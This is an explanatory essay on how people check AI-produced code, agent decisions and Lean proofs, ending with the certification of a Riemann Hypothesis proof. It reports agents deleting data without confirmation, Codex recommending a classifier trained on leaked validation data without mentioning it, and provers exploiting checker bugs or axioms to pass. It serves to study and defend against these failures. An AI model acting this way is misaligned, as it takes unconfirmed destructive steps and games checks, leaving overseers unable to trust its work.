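To train the critic in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one as if they had found it in a review. The researchers asked them to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained a GPT-4 model to write critiques they would rate highly. Because the contractors knew where the bug was,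 they could tell a critique that found it from one that merely sounded thorough.

Raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors. The models also caught many more inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' lower score mainly to their shorter reviews, and also to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

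In OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), some reviewers started from a critique by CriticGPT and could edit it. They often deleted comments and less often added them. Their reviews were more comprehensive than those of people working alone, and they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did by itself while reporting fewer that didn't exist. The paper reports that people with CriticGPT outperformed people without it 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no advantage.

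These results concern the quality of written reviews, not decisions to accept or reject code, and the test programs all had known bugs, so the results don't show how often a critic would persuade someone to reject a correct program. This is a real risk because longer critiques contained more invented bugs as well as more real ones. CriticGPT has a setting for this trade-off, a bonus for each passage criticized. It searches over 28 samples for each program and scores them partly by this bonus, so a larger bonus produces a longer critique.

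Some companies now routinely use AI reviewers, but these miss most known defects in current tests. The best systems in *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a benchmark of 584 code changes, found about a third of the known defects. Gemini Code Assist made useful comments 78.0% of the time but found only 8.1% of the defects, so a team that judged it by how useful its comments were would overrate it. *CR-Bench-v2* recommends using such tools to help human reviewers, not to decide what to merge. Its figures depend partly on Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote the reference reviews and removed defects it considered undetectable.

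*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT with people who had reviewed the same changes. ChatGPT suggested only 10% of the 447 improvements that the human reviewers had proposed. It also raised many issues they had not mentioned, and about 40% of these were meaningful. It could be a useful second reader, but a developer would have to filter out the rest. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025), experts who rated AI reviews of ten pieces of code had mixed opinions of them, and some complained of irrelevant or wrong comments.

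Irrelevant comments waste time, and convincing but wrong ones can lead to changes that break a correct program. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes "systematic overcorrection" when models judge whether code meets its requirements. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) therefore tests whether the program is correct after review, and counts repairs and new faults separately. Suppose 20 of 100 programs are wrong, and a critic's comments lead to fixing 10 of them but breaking 8 correct ones. The number of correct programs rises only from 80 to 82, although the critic found half of the errors.

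### Selecting an agent's consequential decisions

An agent can make a harmful decision without writing faulty code. For example, it might write a bug-free script that deletes the later reservation in every double booking. The owner needs to know that the agent chose to delete those reservations, and to see the command and its result.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, which tests whether a model can act as a monitor by finding such decisions and the evidence for them. The benchmark has three sets of 100 examples.

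For SpecGAP, the researchers removed requirements from a project's description but left the code that carried them out. The monitor has to notice behavior in the code that the description no longer mentions. In one example, the missing requirement says how to score unanswered questions, a choice that can reverse a ranking of AI models. The set contains 484 omitted requirements.

For SilentSwap, the researchers left the description unchanged and made five changes to the meaning of each program. One change replaced exact matching of answers with a looser comparison of their meaning. After each change, the project's existing tests had to pass and a new test written for that change had to fail. The researchers also ran each new test with only the other four changes present, to check that the intended change caused the failure.

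FeedbackTrace uses real coding sessions in which a user corrected the agent, rejected its approach, reported a failure or revised a requirement. The monitor is given the session up to that point and has to identify the decision the user should have been asked to confirm. For example, an agent might delete saved data during a cleanup when the user wanted to keep it.

AI models drafted the labels, and people reviewed them. Two reviewers agreed on 92% to 94% of the labels in each set. Reviewers kept 97% of the SilentSwap drafts without changing their meaning, but only two thirds of the SpecGAP drafts that linked a requirement to its code. For FeedbackTrace, they reworded every description and changed the supporting evidence in 36 of 100 cases. The FeedbackTrace labels can cover only decisions that a user noticed and responded to, so the set may leave out the harmful decisions that are hardest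 to spot.

Sun and colleagues tested eight models, first with the original files or session logs and then with an evidence graph. A program builds this graph without using a language model. For a session, the graph groups each request with the agent's actions and reply. The booking owner's request to "clean up" would appear next to the deletion command and the agent's claim that it had resolved the clashes. For code, the graph groups each result with the conditions and operations that produce it, and links functions that call each other or pass data.

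The best score any model achieved with each type of input was:

| What the monitor had to do | Original material | Evidence graph |
|---|---|---|
| Identify omitted requirements | 0.494 | 0.558 |
| Locate silent changes in the code | 0.560 | 0.708 |
| Identify the decision behind the user's feedback | 0.513 | 0.518 |

All three scores run from 0 to 1, but they measure different things, and none is a percentage of errors caught. The graph helped most with locating changed code. On real sessions, it barely improved the best score, although the average across the eight models rose from 0.42 to 0.47.

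The monitors ran with reasoning turned off or set low, so they might do better with more reasoning. However, their instructions specified that each SilentSwap program contained exactly five changes and that every FeedbackTrace session contained a decision to report. An overseer's tool would not have this information in advance.

A separate test therefore mixed 50 examples that warranted a warning with 50 that didn't, for each of the three sets. With the evidence graph, the hit rates and false-alarm rates were:

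| | Omitted requirements | Silent changes | Real sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76% / 22% | 86% / 58% | 94% / 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 84% / 20% | 88% / 22% | 58% / 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 80% / 16% | 76% / 12% | 54% / 16% |

The graph raised the hit rate in all nine comparisons, by 2 to 12 percentage points (one to six examples out of 50), and lowered the false-alarm rate in eight. Luna's 94% hit rate on real sessions is much less impressive than it sounds, because Luna also gave a warning in 84% of the sessions that didn't need one.

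If GLM-5.3's rates for silent changes held for the booking program's 200 decisions, it would flag about 27 of them, and the owner would find an average of 1.1 errors in ten checks. With its rates for real sessions, she would find 0.6. Both are much better than 0.2, but she would still miss most of the errors. The benchmark measured whole programs and sessions, so GLM-5.3's rates for single decisions could be quite different.

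Finding the relevant evidence is only part of the problem. When Sun and colleagues examined these three models' failures, the evidence was already in the model's input in at least 69% of cases for each set of examples, and in every case for FeedbackTrace.

Sun and colleagues ran the coding agent Codex on five tasks based on published problems, once with the tool and once without. In one task, Codex had to choose the best version of a classifier. The version with the highest score had trained on samples derived from the validation data, which should have stayed separate. Without the tool, Codex recommended this version and did not mention the leak. With the tool, it traced the samples, reported the leak and kept the original version. These results illustrate how the tool can work, but they cover only five known problems, with one run per condition, so they don't establish how often it will.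 The study also did not test whether the tool helps people judge an agent's work.

### Reports on a proof

A proof in ordinary mathematical language can also come with a report showing the reader where to look. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source system that writes such proofs and checks them with separate AI agents. Its verifier can also check proofs written by a person or another system. The verifier looks for the kinds of failure the researchers had seen in AI-written proofs, much as AlphaEvolve's critic looks for known scoring exploits.

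In the full system, the verifier first compares the claim in the proof with the original problem, word by word. This can show that the model added an assumption or proved only a special case. The verifier then checks whether the proof is complete, whether each cited theorem exists and is stated accurately, and whether the subgoals together establish the result. It also applies any rules an expert has supplied.

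Only proofs that pass these checks get a line-by-line review. For each assertion, the verifier records the claim, its justification and the earlier steps it depends on, then marks the assertion as "pass", "fail" or "uncertain". An expert with limited time could start with the uncertain steps.

The system also requires the author of the proof to mark the difficult original steps and explain them in full. The verifier looks for difficult steps that the author failed to mark, and for routine ones marked as original. When the researchers dropped the marking requirement for two problems in probability, the system worked out the easier half of each proof and only sketched the harder half.

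With GPT-5.5 as both author and verifier, QED accepted 17 of 214 attempted proofs, and experts confirmed that all 17 were correct. The experts didn't have to read the other 197. But 17 proofs are too few to rule out a substantial error rate. Even if the 17 were independent, up to about 16% of the proofs that QED accepts could be wrong, at 95% confidence. An and colleagues don't report how many of the rejected proofs were correct, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. They also didn't test whether the reports help mathematicians find errors.

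### Shared blind spots and planted errors

A critic may miss an error for the same reason the author made it. An and colleagues encountered this in their early attempts, when the same model wrote and checked proofs in separate sessions and often overlooked subtle flaws in its own work. Their later result with GPT-5.5 suggests that a strict list of checks can make up for some of this weakness, though they didn't test the list by itself.

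Another remedy is to use critics from different companies, which QED also supports. If two critics each independently catch a third of the errors, together they catch 56%. If they have the same blind spots, the second catches no additional errors. A second critic can also add false alarms. If each independently flags 10% of correct decisions, the overseer has to deal with false alarms on 19% of them.

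It is unclear how independent the critics are in practice. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) studied changes that one AI agent wrote and another reviewed, but its data did not show which models were involved or which changes had defects. The paper suggests planting known errors in realistic changes and comparing reviewers that use the same model as the agent that wrote the change, a related model or an independent one.

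Planted errors can also test human reviewers. If a company plants 20 errors and its reviewers catch 12, their hit rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 81%. The company must choose the errors carefully and remove them before anyone uses the code. McAleese and colleagues found that their inserted bugs were harder to catch and usually more severe than the natural ones people had already detected, so reviewers may catch the two kinds at different rates. Checking that the old tests pass and a new one fails, as SilentSwap does, would at least ensure that each planted error is real and that the existing tests don't reveal it.

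The overseer could also check some of the decisions that the tool didn't flag. This would guard against a blind spot that nobody thought to test, but it is slow. With GLM-5.3's rates for silent changes, the 173 unflagged decisions would contain about one error. If each day the agent made 200 new decisions and she checked two of the unflagged ones, she would find an error about once every three months.

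## Verifying a proof too long to read

A proof checker makes this kind of sampling unnecessary for the steps of a proof, because its kernel checks every inference. The overseer still has to judge what the kernel takes as given: the theorem statement, the definitions it uses, the axioms behind the proof, and the set-up that ran the check. These are usually much shorter than the proof, but an error in any of them can make an accepted proof worthless.

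### A theorem that is true of nothing

Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. An AI system asked to prove it in Lean might return this:

```lean
theorem goldbach (n : Nat) (h1 : 2 < n) (h2 : ∀ k : Nat, n = 2 * k) :
    ∃ p q : Nat, Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime q ∧ p + q = n := by
  have h3 := h2 0
  omega
```

In h2, ∀ means "for every", so the theorem assumes that n equals 2 × k for every k. An even number only has to equal 2 × k for some k, which Lean writes as ∃. The mistake is easy to miss at a glance because the statement mentions a number n greater than 2, the equation n = 2 × k, and two primes that add up to n. No number equals 0, 2, 4 and all the other even numbers at once. The proof sets k to 0, which makes n equal to 0 and contradicts h1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepts the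 proof, although the theorem doesn't apply to 10 or to any other number.

The overseer can expose this mistake by trying to use the theorem. To apply it to 10, she would have to show that 10 = 2 × k for every k, which is false when k = 0. She could also require the prover to give at least one example that meets all the assumptions. This test catches theorems whose assumptions can never be met, but it misses theorems whose assumptions exclude too many cases. If the AI had written h2 correctly but added the assumption n < 100, the number 10 would pass the test even though the theorem would cover only 48 of the infinitely many cases.

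*Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) lists wrong quantifiers like this one among five common kinds of misformalization. The others are definitions that don't match the intended concept, missing or extra assumptions, a different goal, and default number types that change the meaning. For example, an AI that formalizes "3/2 = 1.5" without naming a number type may produce a statement about natural numbers, where division rounds down, and prove that 3/2 = 1.

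They also cite Boris Alexeev, who formalized problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and in 2025 reported many misformalizations. Some mixed up variables or boundary cases, some left out assumptions implicit in the original, and some had turned into different problems. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, an online discussion that Rute (2025) started among Lean users, Alexeev called misformalization the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat.

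Nobody appears to have measured how often AI-written formalizations of research mathematics have this problem. The closest figures are for single steps in coursework, where LeanSide, the system for students, changed the meaning of 2% of correct steps and 19% of incorrect ones. If a research theorem depended on 20 new definitions and each had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one being wrong would be 33%.

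### The audit in order

Rute complained in December 2025 that Lean users had no clear guidance on how to verify an important or disputed theorem. The Lean Language Reference describes a series of increasingly strict checks and recommends choosing among them based on how much one trusts the proof's author. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberate attempts to mislead. This is reasonable even if the AI does not intend to deceive, because training that rewards a model for accepted proofs can also reward it for exploiting a bug in the checker.

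A full audit has five steps:

| Step | What it catches |
|---|---|
| Compile the whole project | Errors, missing files, a main theorem that the build never reaches |
| List the axioms | Hidden gaps and invented assumptions |
| Compare the statement with a trusted version | A theorem that differs from the one claimed |
| Trace the definitions | Familiar names with the wrong meaning |
| Recheck an exported proof with independent kernels | Bugs in one kernel, tampering with the build |

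Rute notes that many proofs by amateurs and AI systems fail to compile. A successful build can also mislead. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* points out that Lean checks only the files included in the build, and the file with the main theorem may not be one of them.

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and anyone can add one:

```lean
axiom shortcut : RiemannHypothesis
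theorem main : RiemannHypothesis := shortcut
```

This compiles without an error, but the command `#print axioms main` would list `shortcut`. A complete proof should list at most Lean's three standard axioms. `propext` treats equivalent statements as equal, `Classical.choice` lets a proof choose an element from any non-empty collection, and `Quot.sound` makes related items equal when a construction groups them together. The list also shows if a distant lemma contains a `sorry`, which the editor's check marks beside the main theorem do not.

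In April 2025 a user noticed that some of the proofs in the paper on DeepSeek-Prover V2, an AI prover, were invalid. These proofs relied on a bug in an old version of Lean that let a failed search command close a goal with `sorry` without warning. According to Niels Voss, who compiled a history of such problems for Rute's discussion, listing the axioms would have revealed the problem.

Another entry to look for is `Lean.trustCompiler`, which means the proof relies on the result of running compiled code. The kernel doesn't check that result, and Lean users have repeatedly exploited compiler bugs to "prove" false statements this way. Alexeev said he had unknowingly posted proofs that rely on compiled code. The solutions that the company Harmonic announced for its AI on problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad also relied on compiled code, so Kim Morrison reviewed each use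 by hand and concluded that they were fine.

For the third step, the overseer needs a challenge file, which contains the intended statement with `sorry` in place of a proof. A tool called comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, which isolates malicious code from the rest of the computer. It then exports the proof as plain data, checks it with the kernel outside the sandbox, and tests whether the theorem matches the challenge. With a correct challenge file, comparator would reject the Goldbach proof above. It would also reject a proof that redefined addition to make a false statement look like a famous one. But if the challenge file itself contained the wrong quantifier, comparator would approve the proof.

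The fourth step is necessary because a definition's name in Lean does not guarantee that it defines what the name suggests. In May 2025, *MENTA v6* (González, 2025) announced a formalization of a condition equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis, "verified without sorry". Five minutes later, another user pointed to a comment in the code that labeled the zeta function a stub, or placeholder. If such a placeholder returned 1 for every input, it would have no zeros, so the claim that all its zeros lie on a certain line would be vacuously true. The code could still compile and use only standard axioms.

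The last step deals with the checker. In 2023 Jannis Limperg wrote Lean code that produced a proof of a false statement and left no sign in the list of axioms. Replaying the stored proof through the kernel catches such tricks, but the kernel can have bugs too. In May 2025 Mario Carneiro found one that could let it accept a false proof while he was working on lean4lean, a separate checker written in Lean. The developers have since fixed the bug.

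According to an overview on Lean's website (2026), Lean has independent kernels written in C++, Rust and Lean itself, and a disagreement between them can expose bugs that no single kernel would catch. Checking a proof with several kernels is especially useful when an AI wrote it, because a model trained against one kernel could learn to exploit its bugs, but those exploits would probably fail on a kernel written by someone else in another language.

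Working from an export also means nobody has to trust the process that created the proof, because whether the exported data contains a valid proof of the right statement doesn't depend on how it was made.

### Finding the definitions to review

A definition can depend on other definitions, and those on still others, so tracing them by hand is slow. Yanahama and Sannai's Lean Atlas draws a Lean project as a graph, with an arrow from each theorem or definition to the ones it uses. Its Lean Compass feature selects the items that could change the meaning of a chosen theorem.

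Compass starts at the theorem and follows the arrows from its statement, but not those from its proof, because the kernel has already checked the proof. When it reaches a definition, it follows all the arrows, since everything in a definition can affect its meaning. It always includes axioms, and it assumes that Lean's standard library and Mathlib, the large public library of formal mathematics, are correct.

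Suppose a better version of the Goldbach theorem used a project definition called `IsEven` in its statement and 300 lemmas in its proof. Compass would show the reviewer the theorem, `IsEven` and whatever `IsEven` depends on. It would hide each of the 300 lemmas unless one of those definitions used it.

Yanahama and Sannai tested Compass on six projects:

| Project | Average reduction | Items for one theorem, before and after |
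|---|---|---|
| Prime number theorem | over 99% | 309 → 1 |
| Carleson's theorem on Fourier series | 96.2% | 1,963 → 5 |
| Brownian motion | 94.4% | 227 → 14 |
| Theoretical physics | 69.0% | 196 → 94 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (milestones) | 59.8% | 23 → 16 |
| Cryptographic signatures | 27.3% | 45 → 22 |

The savings were largest where most of the material was lemmas, and smallest in the cryptography project, where most of it was definitions. The Fermat project here is an earlier one, not Anthropic's.

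These figures count items, not reviewing time, as Yanahama and Sannai acknowledge. They also overstate the benefit for experienced reviewers, who wouldn't read the lemmas to check what a theorem means anyway. The tool saves them the time it takes to work out which definitions matter, but the study didn't measure that time or test whether people who use the tool notice more wrong definitions.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

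Maier (2026) observes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people claim to have solved the problem every year and are nearly always mistaken. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released his proof with a four-page note and no mathematical paper. The Lean code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. Alpöge wrote that serious work began on 6 October and that the breakthrough came on 15 November. He acknowledged that the proof uses techniques outside his field that he does not fully understand.

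The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number s and encodes information about the primes. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2. Mathlib already contained this statement:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
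```

In English, the statement is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is not 1 or one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because Lean gives every function a value everywhere, even though the zeta function has no value at 1.

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities published a joint statement certifying that both the theorem's statement and its proof are correct. They used four criteria that a post on the Xena Project, a blog about formal mathematics, had set out eight days before the release, and their checks covered all five steps of the audit. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints the joint statement in full.

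Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and produced identical export files, so they knew they were all checking the same proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public record of the checks. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), he found that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

To compare the statement, the community wrote a separate file that imports only Mathlib and contains only the hypothesis. Two independent tools, comparator and a comparison mode in a checker called con-leche, confirmed that the statement of Alpöge's theorem was identical to Mathlib's. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the definitions. Sutherland also tested whether he could use the result to prove other statements equivalent to the hypothesis, since a misformalized version would probably fail to imply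 them.

Several checkers then accepted the exported proof. Head Topics reports that nanoda, a kernel written in Rust, took 27 minutes and 42 seconds, and con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds. Lean4lean accepted all 175,187 modules, although five passed only after Sutherland raised a limit on computing steps. Con-leche and another checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false theorem if standard set theory is sound. These proofs address the worry that all the kernels might share a flaw because they implement the same logic.

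Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at the same time. That is almost right, but the formal statement could also differ from the intended theorem, which the checkers can't detect. That risk is small here because the statement is short and many experts have read it.

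Some checks were still running after the certification. The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, but *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that on 22 November, Sutherland's record still showed a recheck of the full export with that kernel in progress. Somebody else may have finished such a check earlier. The unfinished run is not a serious reason for doubt, since several independent checkers had already accepted the complete export.

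The scope of the certificate is easier to misunderstand. The communities certified the classical Riemann Hypothesis. Sutherland's record also covers a generalized version for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function, but not the versions for wider classes of L-functions. Someone who reads that Alpöge proved "the generalized Riemann Hypothesis" could easily credit him with more than the code establishes.

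### Why this audit was unusually easy

The statement of the main theorem in Alpöge's code uses only terms from Mathlib, so the code could define millions of new objects without changing what the theorem means. Under Compass's rule, a reviewer who trusts Mathlib would need to read only that statement.

Mathlib's version also existed before the proof. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe how they developed the theory of these functions in the library, along with a formal statement of the hypothesis and a proof of Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. They could not have tailored the statement to Alpöge's proof, even by accident.

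Other theorems in Mathlib help to confirm the definition of `riemannZeta`, which is too technical to check at a glance. Mathlib includes proofs that the function equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … whenever the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. The first property rules out a placeholder that always returns 1. Together, the two properties determine the function everywhere except at 1, where its value is arbitrary.

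In Rute's discussion, eleven months before the release, Elliot Glazer imagined a website where anyone could submit a proof of Mathlib's `RiemannHypothesis` and learn whether it was valid. He thought people had thoroughly scrutinized this statement by then. Timothy Chow warned there that an ordinary theorem from a new paper would be much harder to verify. He thought an average referee would struggle to tell whether the Lean theorem matched the written one, even with an honest and cooperative author.

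OpenAI's October 2026 release shows the scale of that problem. The company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, so referees need to check those as usual.

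The formalized results need a statement audit, which can take longer when a statement depends on many definitions. One manuscript concerns a region of the complex plane where the zeta function has no zeros. Its formal statement can use Mathlib's zeta function and needs few other definitions. Another manuscript proves a case of the Hodge conjecture, which concerns geometric objects whose definitions build on many others, so its statement would probably take much longer to check. If all 722 manuscripts had Lean proofs and an expert needed two hours to check each statement, the audit would take 1,444 hours, or about nine months of full-time work.

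Passing the audit would not show that the written manuscripts are correct. A Lean version can prove something different from the text it accompanies, as Bastounis and colleagues found with OpenAI's earlier Navier–Stokes proof.

### Whether a certificate is enough

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and that it should give them insight. Code that nobody understands does not meet this standard, even if the kernels accept it. James Maynard, a number theorist and Fields Medallist at Oxford, welcomed the solution but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

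This objection is also about what mathematicians hope to learn from a proof. Understanding AI quotes Terence Tao as saying in March that mathematicians prize problems like this one partly because they expect a solution to require new mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. A certificate doesn't explain the new mathematics or the connection. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) likewise reports doubts about how useful AI-generated proofs are if nobody can fully understand them.

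Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that many AI-written proofs are too big for people to digest, and that a machine check is, for now, the closest thing to confirmation. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* adds that evaluating a new result can take years, and that formalization can reduce that work. Human proofs are not a perfect standard either, as De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge, because they often contain gaps and small mistakes.

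Mathematicians know that Alpöge's proof is correct but can't yet follow it. They can read a rival 940-page manuscript on the Riemann Hypothesis, which Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI, but they don't yet know whether its argument is correct. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that, by Masullo's own account, the manuscript is far from ready and has a number of problems.

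Which of these is more useful depends on what a mathematician wants to do. Hundreds of papers and books explore what would follow if the hypothesis were true. Anyone who wants to rely on those consequences only needs to know that it is true, and the certificate is stronger evidence of that than a referee's opinion of a very long paper would be. But a mathematician who wants to adapt the method to another problem needs to understand how it works.

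People may come to understand this proof without reading all of it. Alpöge first said the written argument was more than 250,000 pages long, then admitted that he was joking. Landymore puts it at about 60,000 pages, and Alpöge expects most of the material to prove unnecessary. Mint (2026) reports that Alpöge wrote in his note that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. He now wants to simplify the argument. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already posted a draft that explains some of the methods. Early reviewers say that a central idea is to carry over techniques from the Weil conjectures, which concern equations over finite number systems.

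The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not accepted the certificate as sufficient. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to unwire.hk. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, told BBC News that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era". In early December the institute had not decided whether to award the prize to Alpöge, and no journal had published a complete human-readable account.
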